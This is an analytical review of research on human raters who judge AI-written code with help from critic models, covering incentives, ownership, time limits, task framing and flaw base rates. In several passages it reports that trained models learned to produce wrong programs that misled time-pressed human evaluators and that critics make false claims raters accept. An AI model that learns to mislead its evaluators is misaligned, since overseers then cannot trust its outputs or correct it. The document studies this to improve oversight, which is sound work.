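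Such a student has a fairly strong motive to check, since raising *p* from 0.7 to 0.9 earns another $1.60 per program. A student who claims only 75% both times earns just 40 cents more for the same work, so the scheme gives cautious people less reason to check than confident ones. But the coin-tosser already averages $5 of a possible $9, so checking can add at most $4 to that.

A payment scheme is called a proper scoring rule if honest reports earn the most. Wen and colleagues point out that theirs is not one, because they wanted to discourage students from answering "unsure", and they warn against reading the confidence figures as probabilities. But a proper rule can weaken the motive to check the program. Suppose the pay were $9 minus $8 times the square of the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Pay would still range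 from $1 to $9, but a claim of 75% would earn $8.50 or $4.50, and "unsure" would earn $7 either way. Certainty would now pay best only when *p* was above 0.875. However, raising *p* from 0.7 to 0.9 would earn an honest student only 90 cents more, and a student who answered "unsure" would get $7 without reading the program. A company that wants both honest confidence and a strong motive to check has to put more money at stake.

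The cost-benefit account calls for some caution, because the students' answers did not simply follow the payment scheme. When the trained model's wrong programs misled them, most of the additional wrong approvals came at 75% confidence, not 100%. A student who really had a 75% chance of being right halved their expected pay, from $7 to $3.50, by saying so. Wen and colleagues conjecture that students knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

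The students had several dollars at stake on each program and used most of their ten minutes, so a lack of motive doesn't explain why they approved so many wrong ones. The problem was *d* in the inequality, because their checks would not have revealed the errors. A bigger bonus helps with that only if it leads people to better tests.

### Paying for right answers when an AI might know them

Once raters have a critic, paying for correct verdicts can make overreliance worse. Suppose a rater is right 70% of the time working alone and would be right 80% of the time by copying the critic's verdict. Under Wen and colleagues' scheme, copying earns the rater 80 cents more per program on average and takes a few seconds. Checking earns more than copying only if it makes the rater more accurate than the critic, and fewer raters can expect that as the critic improves.

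Wen and colleagues had to guard against something similar. During a training round they removed evaluators whose submissions looked like ChatGPT output, and they disabled copying in the interface so that nobody could paste the code into a chatbot. When a company supplies a critic, raters can rely on a model's judgment without leaving the rating form.

Most companies also couldn't run this scheme, because it requires knowing the right answer. Wen and colleagues had a benchmark's hidden tests, but a company usually pays for ratings because it has no such tests, so it can only reward agreement with other raters or with a senior reviewer. If everyone sees the same critique, the safest way to agree with the others is to keep whatever the critic wrote. Inserting bugs into some of the code would partly solve this, since the company knows where they are and can mix them into ordinary work. It can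 then reward raters for finding a known flaw that the critic missed, which is the effort that paying for agreement discourages.

### Annotators who corrected an AI

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a much larger experiment on pay, with 2,784 online workers. The task involved no code, but it was closer to rating than to programming. On each screen, workers saw a table from a company report and a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had in fact prepared the figures by hand. They measured performance on seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

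Half the annotators were told beforehand that the most accurate 10% would receive a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task. The offer made no meaningful difference to accuracy or to the number of errors that annotators let through.

This doesn't contradict the maze result. The maze bonus came with every correct answer, and each participant experienced both rates. An average annotator had a one-in-ten chance of £0.75, which is worth 7.5 pence, and many may have thought they had no chance. Beck and colleagues also suggest that the annotators were already doing their best. A bonus can make people check numbers more carefully, but it can't teach them the reporting rules. The annotators caught 82% of the errors that amounted to a misspelt number, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules.

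The same limit should apply to raters. Pay might help them catch bugs that a slow reading would reveal, but it won't help much when the code uses a library they don't know, unless the bonus is large enough to make reading the documentation worthwhile.

Small amounts of extra work mattered more than the bonus. Annotators who had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong marked fewer figures as wrong than the others did. They missed more of the AI's errors but also rejected fewer of its correct figures, so overall accuracy did not suffer (68% with the requirement and 66% without it). The pre-filled critique form has a similar imbalance in effort, since a rater who adds a bug that the critic missed has to find it and describe it from scratch. If raters respond to effort as these annotators did, the form would produce omission errors even among raters who don't particularly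 trust the critic.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else in the study. A week before the task, 1,230 of the annotators had answered six questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical ones were more accurate. They caught more of the AI's errors but also rejected more of its correct figures. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so scepticism may accompany some other trait that makes people good at this task. Four of the seven figures were wrong, which favoured the sceptics.

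Raters who use a critic model can be sceptical of the code, the critique or both, so a company selecting raters by attitude would need to ask about each separately.

### Three senses of ownership

Developers often say they check AI-written code because it is theirs. *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (2026) points out that "my code" can mean code I wrote, inherited, maintain or am expected to repair. Three senses of ownership matter for comparing developers with raters: having written the code, having to maintain it, and being answerable for the verdict on it.

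AI assistance seems to weaken people's sense of having written the code more than their sense of being answerable for it. *It Is Not My Code Anymore* cites a study by Seo, Deldari and Mentis, in which 30 participants felt that code was less theirs the more an AI had contributed to it. Their willingness to accept accountability for it in a working system stayed comparatively stable.

Professional norms fit this pattern. All four practitioners in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* hold the human responsible for the outcome, and one of them, Armin Ronacher, treats every line as if he had written it himself. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), an analysis of developers' online discussions, found wide support for the principle that whoever submits AI-written code owns it, and some organisations have made this a formal rule. People may not always live up to the norm,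 though, and one of the practitioners admits to no longer reading much code.

A rater didn't write the code and won't maintain it, so they can be accountable only for their verdict. Even that accountability is limited, because the rater doesn't decide how the company uses the verdict. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) advises making people responsible only for what they control. By this standard, a rater can fairly be held responsible for a comment they kept or deleted, but not for what a model eventually learns from it.

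It is less clear who is accountable for an AI-written comment. The recent surveys mostly cover AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that reviewers of AI-written changes valued a clear statement of who owned the change. They also said they withheld approval more often when they remained unsure. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also surveyed 239 practitioners, perhaps the same ones, and found that they wanted an identifiable owner after the change was merged. Both papers rely on self-reports.

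By analogy, a critic's comment also needs an owner who can explain it and withdraw it if it is wrong. An AI reviewer at a software company usually posts comments under its own name, so a developer who disagrees with one can ignore it. With the pre-filled form, however, the rater submits the critic's comments as part of their own critique. That should make raters feel more responsible for a false comment, provided they think of the finished critique as theirs.

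### Whether ownership makes people careful or lenient

The main reason to expect care from people who own the code is that they will have to maintain it, which gives them a larger *s* and makes more checks worth the effort. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed another 2,590 in July and August 2026. Reviewers reported that authors who used AI often took poor care of the changes they submitted, and that this added to the reviewers' work. If the cause is a weaker sense of ownership, raters, who have no ties to the code, should be even less careful and approve more flawed code.

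Ownership may well make developers more lenient, too, since people tend to defend what they have made. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 31% of respondents agreed that authors now take comments on their code less personally than before AI assistance, and 12% disagreed. Interviewees suggested a weaker sense of ownership as one reason. Some reviewers also felt freer to raise small complaints, since the author would often pass them to an AI agent. If distance from the code makes criticism easier to accept, a rater should judge model-written code more severely than developers judge their own, and approve fewer flaws. The same distance could also make a rater quicker to accept a critic's false complaint, since the rater has no work of their own to defend.

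Raters do produce critiques, and there is some evidence that they judge their own leniently. While McAleese and colleagues were collecting training data, each contractor who had inserted a bug compared three critiques from the critic model with one made from their own description of the bug. The contractors typically rated their own critique higher than independent raters did, although they occasionally found one of the model's more helpful or more comprehensive.

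Pride is only one possible reason for the contractors' inflated ratings of their own critiques. Because they had created the bug they were describing, they knew exactly where it was and why it mattered. Their description may therefore have seemed clearer to them than to anyone else, and they may have cared more than others about whether a critique mentioned the bug. The paper doesn't report how large the inflation was, but it does show that a person's rating of their own critique is not a safe measure of its quality.

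With a critic, the inflation could depend on how much of a comment the rater wrote. Raters may defend a false comment they wrote unaided because it is theirs, but be readier to delete the same comment if it came in a pre-filled form. That would fit the frequent deletions by the CriticGPT contractors. But once raters have reworded a comment, they may start to regard it as their own and stop doubting it. Nobody has tested this, though a test would require little more than asking raters to reconsider comments they had written, edited or merely kept.

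The two cases concern different senses of ownership, so they don't really conflict. Having to maintain code gives people a reason to look for flaws, while having written it makes flaws harder to admit. Developers face both pressures and raters face neither, so comparing the two groups can't separate the effects. A company could separate them by telling a random half of its raters that they would later have to repair any code they approved. If having to maintain code makes people careful, this half should approve flawed code less often. They might also accept more of the critic's false complaints, because rejecting sound code would create no extra work for them, while approving bad code would mean an afternoon of repairs.

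## Time limits and the chance to run the code

Raters don't always have less time than developers. The CriticGPT contractors took a median of about fifty minutes per critique, and they could run the code. They declined only 4% of tasks, usually because the task was broken or not in English. The students who judged programs for Wen, Zhong and colleagues could also run code, but had only ten minutes per program. Developers mostly set their own pace, though they have deadlines and other work.

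*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) repeats a common rule of thumb that nobody should review more than 200 lines of code an hour. The answers in McAleese and colleagues' training data averaged between 300 and 400 tokens, or perhaps forty lines of Python, which would take twelve minutes at that speed. The contractors spent fifty minutes, about four times as long, but that included writing the critique. The students' ten minutes would cover 33 lines. Working out whether an unfamiliar algorithm is right for every input probably takes longer per line than ordinary review, so ten minutes may be too little even for a short program.

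The students used about nine of their ten minutes on average, so the limit probably cut some checks short. But more time for raters might not have solved the whole problem. Wen and colleagues used two reward models for their question-answering task, and false approvals still rose with the one trained on judgements made without a time limit. This suggests that a model can learn to mislead hurried people even when the judgements used to train it were not rushed. The people who were misled had only three minutes per question, however, so it is unknown how they would have done with more.

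### Workloads, piece rates and hard limits

Developers are under pressure mainly from their workload. No single review has a time limit, but time spent on one delays other work. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 42% of developers reported more pressure to review quickly than before, and 13% reported less. Interviewees attributed the pressure to the volume of changes, not wanting to delay colleagues, team culture and impatient code authors. Most respondents in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also said that AI-written changes had increased the amount they had to review. A developer with a long queue can still decide to read a risky change closely and skim a harmless one.

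A piece rate pays a fixed amount per task, so each extra minute lowers the rater's hourly earnings. If a task pays $20, a rater who finishes in thirty minutes earns $40 an hour, while one who spends ten more minutes reading a library's documentation earns $30. In the cost-benefit account, this raises the cost of every check. Under a hard time limit, a rater loses little by using extra minutes before time runs out, but can't complete a check that takes longer than the time left, however much is at stake.

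Companies that hire people for such work also use mixtures of these. Handshake, which runs annotation projects for AI labs, times each task and pays nothing beyond a cap based on the average time for similar tasks. Raters who reach the cap must still submit the task, and any later revisions are also unpaid. They have no financial reason to hurry until they reach the cap, but any checking after that is unpaid. Because the cap is based on an average, pay runs out on the tasks that take longest, which are likely to include code with a well-hidden bug. Prolific, a platform for online studies, sets a hard limit. According to its *Why does my submission show as timed-out?*, participants can't submit after the maximum time, and researchers typically don't pay them for the attempt.

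Raters often describe the time as too short. AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Of these workers, 69% had to meet "average estimated times" for their tasks, and more than half of that group felt the times were often too short for accurate work. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it on for this reason. One video reviewer said a video could last three hours while the pay covered five minutes. Another worker described tasks that expired after an hour, leaving the worker unpaid for the time already spent.

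The survey went out through social media and worker networks, so it may have attracted people with complaints. Many respondents rated search results or general chatbot answers, and their median wage was $15 an hour, so their conditions may differ from those of experienced programmers hired to judge code. Their habit of skipping tasks still matters for training data, because if careful raters skip the answers that need the most time, those answers will go to raters willing to rush them or go unrated.

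### Does hurry increase reliance on AI?

In experiments, time pressure has a fairly small effect on how much people rely on AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 pathology professionals estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with advice from an AI. The researchers measured how far participants moved from their own estimate towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). The average was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier paper that appears to describe the same experiment, reports that participants' confidence in their answers was almost identical in the two conditions.

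*Offloading Score* (2026) reports a similar result for people who used AI tools to complete tasks. Those with less time relied on the AI more (p = 0.018). They tended to delegate the work and use the output with few changes. Neither result measures overreliance, because relying more on an AI that is usually right can be a sensible response to a deadline.

Checking a critic's output can use up some of a rater's limited time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial from late 2024 in which reviewers who were shown AI-written patches spent 5.5% longer looking at a change. The patches were meant for the code's authors, but reviewers felt responsible for checking them too. The delay disappeared when the company collapsed the patches in the reviewers' view. Tufano and colleagues' reviewers may also have lost some time checking the AI review.

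Reviewers who set their own pace can take extra time to check a critic's comments. Under a hard limit, checking them leaves less time for the rest of the code. If a rater has ten minutes and four comments that take two minutes each to check, two minutes remain for finding anything the critic missed.

### Choosing between two programs in twenty minutes

McAleese and colleagues also tested their critic with raters who could not run code and had only twenty minutes per problem. The critic seemed to raise accuracy slightly, but the difference was not significant. The problems came from programming contests, whose test suites show which solutions are correct. For each problem, the researchers sampled solutions from GPT-4 until they had one that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors from the same pool as in the main experiments then decided which was correct, with a critique of each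 program. Accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder.

The researchers suspect that far more computation went into the solutions than into the critiques. GPT-4 seldom solved problems that were hard enough to challenge the contractors, so finding a correct solution took many samples. Each program got one critique, from an early critic without the search method used in the main experiments. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a single critique from a similar model may well miss the error in one of the other 99. The researchers did not test in any detail whether giving the critic more computation would have helped.

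Their explanation is plausible, but the contractors' working conditions could also explain the result. If a critique is that a program fails when two intervals touch, a rater with a Python interpreter can test it in a minute. Checking it by hand could take most of the contractors' twenty minutes, in which they also had to understand the problem, two programs and another critique.

Choosing between two programs also requires a critic that can tell them apart. Let *t* be the chance that the critic reports a serious bug in the failing program, and *f* the chance that it reports one in the correct program. Suppose a contractor picks the program without a reported bug, and tosses a coin if the critic faults both or neither. This contractor is right with probability

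*1/2 + (t − f)/2*.

A critic that finds fault with 80% of failing programs and 70% of correct ones raises accuracy from 50% to only 55%. It finds most of the bugs, but it makes so many false claims that it barely helps a contractor decide whether a program is correct. A contractor who could judge 65% of programs correctly alone would do better to ignore it.

The average effect could also be small because the critiques helped contractors on some problems and misled them on others. The paper does not report how often contractors followed a false comment. Researchers would have to vary the time limit, access to an interpreter and the number of critiques separately to find out which explanation is right. Until then, the experiment is equally weak evidence for the claims that time pressure makes critics useless and that better critics would overcome it.

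### Seeing what the code does

More direct evidence on running code comes from a study of programmers, *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023). The 17 participants, mostly students, used an editor with an AI assistant. For eight of them, the editor also showed the values of variables beside each line and updated them after every edit. The other nine could run the code with a button and add print statements to see intermediate values.

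Participants had ten minutes for each of two tasks, and all of them saw the same five AI suggestions for a given task. One task was to find the most frequent pair of adjacent letters in a text, breaking ties alphabetically, and none of its suggestions was fully correct. The other was to compute statistics from a table about dogs, and two of its suggestions were correct.

| Outcome | With live values (8 people) | Without (9 people) |
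|---|---|---|
| Letter pairs: submitted wrong code without noticing (overreliance) | 0 | 3 |
| Dog data: ran out of time while still checking (underreliance) | 0 | 3 |

One person is in both rows, so five of the nine people without live values made at least one of the errors. Neither difference is significant on its own (p = 0.206 for each), so the experiment suggests a benefit but does not establish it. Ferdowsi and colleagues also use "underreliance" loosely, applying it to people who had not finished checking, whereas the usual definition requires someone to reject correct advice. A rater in the same position might reject the code, approve it or guess.

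All three people who overrelied had missed the rule about ties. One never ran the code. The other two ran only one suggestion, on the example they had been given, and did not notice that two pairs were equally common. One of these two also trusted a code comment that incorrectly described ties as being resolved alphabetically. A critic's comments are also plain-language claims about code, and raters may be just as tempted to believe them without a test.

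Five of the eight people with live values found the problem by looking at intermediate values, which showed several pairs with the same count. Only one person without live values found it that way. The others could have obtained the same information, but they would have had to decide what to print, run the code again and match the output to the right line.

### Which claims a run can settle

Running code shows what it does with one input. To check a critic model's claim that a function crashes on an empty list, a rater can call the function on one and see the result within seconds. Raters who can run the code should accept fewer false claims of this kind, even when they have little time.

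A security claim is just as easy to test if it names an attack. To check the critic's point about similarly named directories, a rater can create "/safedir-old/keys.txt" and see whether the function opens it. But if the critic says only that the code "could create vulnerabilities", the rater can't tell what to run, and no number of harmless runs would disprove the claim. Claims about design are even harder to test, since no output shows whether a program will be difficult to extend. Ferdowsi and colleagues note that live values don't help people judge the quality of code.

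Running the code may not reveal that it misses a requirement. The live display showed that several letter pairs were tied, but only someone who remembered the rule about ties would see this as a problem. If a critic names the missing rule, the rater knows what to test. Otherwise, the rater has to think of both the rule and an input that would expose the omission. Access to an interpreter should therefore reduce the acceptance of false claims more than it reduces omission errors. The false claims that raters still accept should mostly be vague ones about security and design.

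### Which findings should change under each limit

Under a short hard limit, raters should be even more likely than programmers to skip looking things up and to be convinced by a few passing tests. Participants in Perry and colleagues' study had up to two hours, so a rater with ten minutes has much less time for a web search. If the form is prefilled with the critic's comments, a rater who runs out of time also submits the unchecked ones, including any false claims. If the form starts empty, the rater leaves out the comments they didn't get to, true ones as well as false.

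A piece rate should strengthen the same two findings even on tasks that raters could easily finish in time, because each search reduces what they can earn per hour. It also gives them more reason to leave a pre-filled form unchanged, so they should accept more false claims and make more omission errors. If paid time is capped, these effects should appear mainly on long tasks, after the paid time runs out.

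When people have a heavy workload, overreliance should be strongest for code that looks routine, because people who choose where to spend their time will skim whatever seems safe. Raters who get the same pay for every answer and know nothing about how the code will be used have less basis for choosing what to skim.

Raters who have fifty minutes and an interpreter should make fewer errors from haste than hurried programmers do, but the difference should be much smaller for errors caused by missing knowledge. The CriticGPT contractors had time to look up an unfamiliar library and still missed bugs that depended on knowing it.

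## Task framing: writing code, judging it, or searching it for bugs

Task framing is how the instructions define the job and what counts as doing it well. People with the same time and tools can find different flaws depending on what they think the job is.

A developer is trying to get a program to work. Checking a suggestion interrupts that, and once the output looks right, the developer has a reason to move on. A rater's whole task is to judge the code, so checking is part of the job. Some forms also ask raters to list bugs, and a rater who submits an empty list may worry about looking lazy.

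Asking people to look for bugs could change their verdicts by drawing their attention to problems they would otherwise overlook, or by lowering how much evidence they need to call something a bug. Either change should reduce false approvals, but lower standards of evidence should also lead raters to accept more of a critic's false claims, which better-directed attention need not do. To tell the two apart, an experiment has to count wrong complaints as well as bugs found.

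### Reviewers who knew to look for security problems

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 people review 160 lines of Java that registered users for a web service. Most were software engineers, and 71% had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers had inserted two security flaws. One wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file whenever a database error occurred. The other protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly.

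All participants were told to assume that the code compiled and passed its tests. One group received no further instructions. The other three were told that the researchers were interested in security issues, and two of these groups also had a checklist to work through.

| Instructions | People | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 46% | 61% |
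| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist for this code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The paper prints 61% for the last figure, but its own count is 28 of 41.)

Among the instructed reviewers, 72% found at least one of the two vulnerabilities, compared with 24% of the uninstructed reviewers. This threefold difference is a very large effect for a sentence or two of instructions. The paper describes the instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability because it compares odds rather than percentages.

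The uninstructed reviewers had nothing to do except review, yet three quarters of them found neither flaw. So having judgement as one's whole task offers less protection than one might expect. Knowing what kind of problem to look for did help. A rater who is asked only how good an answer is may be closer to the uninstructed reviewers than to the other three groups.

The instruction seems to have helped mainly by drawing reviewers' attention to security. Nine of the uninstructed reviewers said they missed the logged password because they were focusing on something other than security, while only one person in the group that received the instruction alone gave this reason. But the most common reason that group gave for missing MD5 was not knowing enough about it. The checklists made no significant difference, even though both had an item for each flaw. One reviewer with a checklist had considered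 MD5 and thought it was a good choice.

The experiment by Braz and colleagues supports the prediction that searching for bugs reduces false approvals. They do not report how many false complaints each group made, so it is unclear whether the instruction also lowered people's standards and made them accept more false claims. Their material would suit such a count. They had tried to remove every other problem from the code, so most of the additional security complaints were presumably wrong or trivial.

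### The hint that Perry's participants received

The participants in Perry and colleagues' experiment were in between these groups. They were told they would "solve a series of security-related programming problems", but learned only afterwards that the researchers would check their solutions for security mistakes. Until then, as far as participants knew, success meant solving the problem. The wording of some tasks also suggested danger, but that of the database and number-formatting tasks did not.

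Such hints can matter when people write code as well as when they review it. Braz and colleagues cite a study by Naiakshina and colleagues in which 40 computer science students had to program password storage. Half were asked for a secure solution, and 12 of them achieved at least some security. None of the students whose instructions didn't mention security stored the passwords securely.

Perry's participants got a weaker hint than that, but developers at work often get none. If the hint made people more careful, the experiment may understate how much insecure code developers accept at work. The hint alone can't explain the difference between the two groups, because both received it, but it could have widened the difference. A security hint helps most if it prompts someone to look something up, and people with an assistant may have been less likely to do so.

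The same experiment could therefore overestimate how many security flaws some raters miss and underestimate how many others do. Raters explicitly told to search for security flaws should miss fewer than Perry's participants did. Raters who only judge whether an answer meets the request have less of a hint to look for flaws than those participants had, and may well miss more.

### Does knowing that a model wrote the code make people suspicious?

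Raters also know that a model wrote the code, which could in itself prompt them to search for bugs. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 64.9% of the developers surveyed reported less initial trust in AI-written changes than in human-written ones. But they answered the questions about both kinds of change on the same page, which may have encouraged them to exaggerate the difference.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, measured what reviewers did instead of asking them. The reviewers were 32 practitioners from 20 organisations, who had an average of seven years of experience. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. People had written all the code, and the researchers had added some faults. In two of the four files, a header attributed one or two passages to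 a fictional AI tool and gave the prompt that had supposedly produced them. The researchers rotated the headers so that some participants saw a passage with a header and others saw it without one.

Participants looked at a passage for longer when it had the AI label. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, on one 25-line passage and about five seconds, or a third, on a six-line passage. On the shortest passages it made almost no difference. The researchers also measured how far the eyes jumped between resting points, since longer jumps suggest skimming rather than line-by-line reading. The label did not detectably change this distance, although many participants believed they had read the labelled code more thoroughly.

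It is unknown whether the extra time helped participants find more faults. Khojah and colleagues did not score the reviews for this, and they told participants in advance that they would not assess their performance. The result therefore shows only that people paid attention for longer. They could equally have found more bugs, reported more that did not exist, or just taken longer to reach the same verdict.

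The extra time may have come from checking the code against the prompt rather than from distrust of AI. The header included a prompt, which the unlabelled passages lacked, and 14 participants reported using it in their review. Some looked back and forth between the prompt and the code to check that they matched. Testing a label without a prompt would have separated the two explanations. Raters always have the original request, so they have a reason to compare it with the code whatever they think of the model.

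The interviews suggest that suspicion affects what people look for as much as how carefully they look. Twenty participants said they had applied the same criteria to all the code. Of the other twelve, those who trusted AI more tended to check the labelled code for poor style, and those who trusted it less tended to check its logic. Raters who expect a model to get the logic right may therefore overlook a logical error and fill their critiques with nitpicks.

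One game developer said that strangely complex code from a person probably has a reason behind it, but the same code from an AI just looks strange. Raters who don't give AI code this benefit of the doubt should be better at catching errors in programs like those in Wen, Zhong and colleagues' experiment, where tangled logic hid the errors. But they could also be more likely to believe a critic that wrongly calls unusual code a bug.

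Experiments give little sign that labelling code as machine-written strongly affects whether people accept it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* summarises one by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labelled as human or AI work. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. In an older study by Huang and colleagues, 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when they were labelled as machine-written, but the machine was an automated repair tool that predated modern language models.

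An AI label may affect raters less than developers, because raters see only model-written code. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a paper about suspicion in online book reviews, cites research in which people penalised AI-written text when they believed it was mixed with human writing. Jarmak warns that an AI label may stop standing out when nearly every change carries it. A rater who has already judged hundreds of answers has probably stopped reacting to the fact that a model wrote them.

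Even if raters stay suspicious, they are suspicious of every answer, which could lower all their scores by a similar amount without changing which answer they prefer. They may also suspect the critic's comments, since a model wrote those too, which would protect against false claims as well as false approvals.

### One false comment in four kinds of output

The harm from accepting a false claim depends on what the rater has to submit. At different points, McAleese and colleagues had contractors write critiques, rate answers, choose between two answers, and judge the critiques themselves.

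Suppose the request is for a function that averages a list of numbers and returns 0 if the list is empty. Answer A does this correctly and deserves 7 out of 7. The critic generates a false comment that A crashes on an empty list, although an earlier line handles that case. The rater believes the comment and now thinks A deserves 4.

| Output | What the rater submits | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
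| Written critique | A list of problems that includes the crash | Anything trained on the critique learns a false claim |
| Score | 4 instead of 7 | The reward model learns to undervalue a sound answer |
| Choice between A and an answer worth 6 | The other answer | Training favours the worse answer |
| Choice between A and an answer worth 2 | A | None |
| Judgement on the critique | A high mark for the critic's comment | The critic learns to make more such claims |

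In a choice, the false comment matters only if it changes the ranking. If A is better than the other answer by *g* points and the comment costs it *k* points, the order reverses when *k* is greater than *g*. A false comment about the worse answer can't reverse the order at all. Choices therefore filter out many of the false claims that would distort a score. (If the company uses scores only to rank answers, the same filter applies to them.)

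The filter should weaken as models improve. A single false comment seldom determines which answer a rater prefers when one works and the other doesn't, because *g* is large, but almost any false comment can do so when both answers are sound and differ only in clarity. Reversing the order of two nearly equal answers once does little harm, but if a critic repeats the same false claim about the same harmless construction, the reversals add up and train the model to avoid that construction.

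A score has no such filter, and a critique also changes the question a rater is answering. McAleese and colleagues ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

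Much of the difference probably reflects real problems that the first rater missed. The 24% also comes only from answers that the critic had already faulted, so the two groups of answers were not alike. But some of the difference could come from framing, because a rater who sees a complaint with an answer judges whether the complaint is right rather than how good the answer is. The researchers relied on the reviewers' judgement that the problems were real, so the 24% includes any false claims the reviewers believed. In the remaining 76%, the complaint did not lead to a substantially lower rating, which is further evidence against blind deference.

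Believing a false comment while judging a critique probably does the most widespread damage, because the error goes into the critic's training and the critic may then show similar claims to every rater who uses it. However, the form for this task also covers false claims most directly, with a question about invented bugs. If that question works like Braz and colleagues' security instruction, contractors should catch more false claims when they judge someone else's critique than when they edit a pre-filled one. But they have four critiques to check at once, and the description of the known bug may distract them from everything else.

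The comparison suggests a simple change to the pre-filled form. Raters could mark each of the critic's comments as real or invented before submitting the form, so that they have to look for errors in the critique as well as in the code. As with the security instruction, this should help mainly with false claims that raters could recognise but didn't think to question. Marking every comment would also take time, and raters might make it up by reading less of the code that the critic didn't mention.

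## How often the code is flawed and how often the critic is right

Researchers who run bug-finding experiments usually choose or prepare code that they know to be flawed. McAleese and colleagues' main evaluation sets contained only answers with inserted or detected bugs. Ordinary rating and programming involve both sound and flawed code, in unknown proportions. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives a rough figure for one kind of code. It covers 14,446 patches, or proposed changes to a program, that AI agents wrote for a public benchmark and that passed its tests. A stricter set of tests rejected 18.6% of them. If the stricter tests are fair, a developer who keeps every patch that passes the ordinary tests keeps a flawed one almost one time in five.

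The share of flawed code determines how often a critic's complaint is justified, and how often code is sound when the critic doesn't complain.

### One critic, different batches of code

Suppose, for illustration, that a critic flags 80% of flawed answers and 30% of sound ones. The table shows the results when it reviews three batches of 100 answers.

| Flawed answers in the batch | Answers flagged | Flagged answers that are flawed | Answers not flagged | Unflagged answers that are flawed |
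|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 75 | 72 (96%) | 25 | 18 (72%) |
| 50 | 55 | 40 (73%) | 45 | 10 (22%) |
| 10 | 35 | 8 (23%) | 65 | 2 (3%) |

The critic is equally good in every row. A flag multiplies the odds that an answer is flawed by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, but the odds before the flag are nine to one in the first batch and one to nine in the last.

A rater who accepts nine flags in ten is therefore sensible in the first batch but careless in the last, where fewer than one flag in four is justified. Assuming that unflagged answers are correct is a mistake in the first batch, where most of them are flawed, but fairly safe in the last.

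A rater who follows this critic on every answer gives 21 wrong verdicts in the first batch and 29 in the last. A rater who reads nothing and calls every answer flawed in the first batch and sound in the last would make only ten errors in each. Those verdicts would be useless for training, but they show that a rater can score well on a lopsided batch without checking carefully. The critic helps most in the mixed batch, where following it cuts the errors from 50 to 25.

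The calculation treats each flag as a single claim about the whole answer, but a real critique contains several comments, and some can be false even when the answer is flawed. Every answer in the CriticGPT experiments had a bug, yet contractors still had false claims to delete. Because the experiments included no bug-free answers, they could not measure how often a false claim makes a rater reject one.

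McAleese and colleagues included some unmodified answers in the critic's training data, but the large majority had inserted bugs. Because nearly all the answers it was trained on had flaws, the critic may report problems too readily in ordinary answers.

### How long to search when the critic finds nothing

The share of flawed code also affects how much checking is worthwhile. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, adapts a model from search theory, in which the chance of still not having found a flaw shrinks by the same proportion with each minute of looking. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is flawed, *k* the average time it takes to find a flaw that is there, and *b* the time saved by finding it now rather than later. The best time to spend searching is

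*k* × ln(*p* × *b* / *k*),

or nothing if this is negative. At that point, another minute of searching would save less than a minute on average.

In Lijo's example, *k* is five minutes and *b* is 590 minutes. With those values, a rater should spend about 22 minutes on each unflagged answer in the batch with 90 flawed answers and about six minutes in the batch with ten. A rater who got used to the mostly sound batch and still spent six minutes on each unflagged answer in the other would miss 28% of the flaws in those answers, instead of about 1%.

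The model overestimates how many flaws a rater can find, because no amount of searching would reveal a flaw that the rater lacks the knowledge to recognise. It also counts all the harm from a missed flaw, though most of that harm falls on the company rather than the rater. But it explains why someone can be right to check much less than before if the code really has improved.

Lijo tested the prediction about misplaced trust on AI reviewers that checked the figures in short financial briefs. When told that the error rate in the drafts was a tenth of its true value, the reviewers checked seven fewer of the nine figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when told the true rate. The reviewers had explicit instructions about the consequences of errors, and the result is not direct evidence about people. Raters usually get no error rate and have to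 learn from experience how often they find an error.

### Do people miss flaws because flaws are rare?

People do seem to miss a larger share of targets when, in their experience, targets are rare. In the classic experiment, *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), participants searched cluttered images, somewhat like airport baggage scans, for a particular kind of object. According to Kunar's summary, they missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

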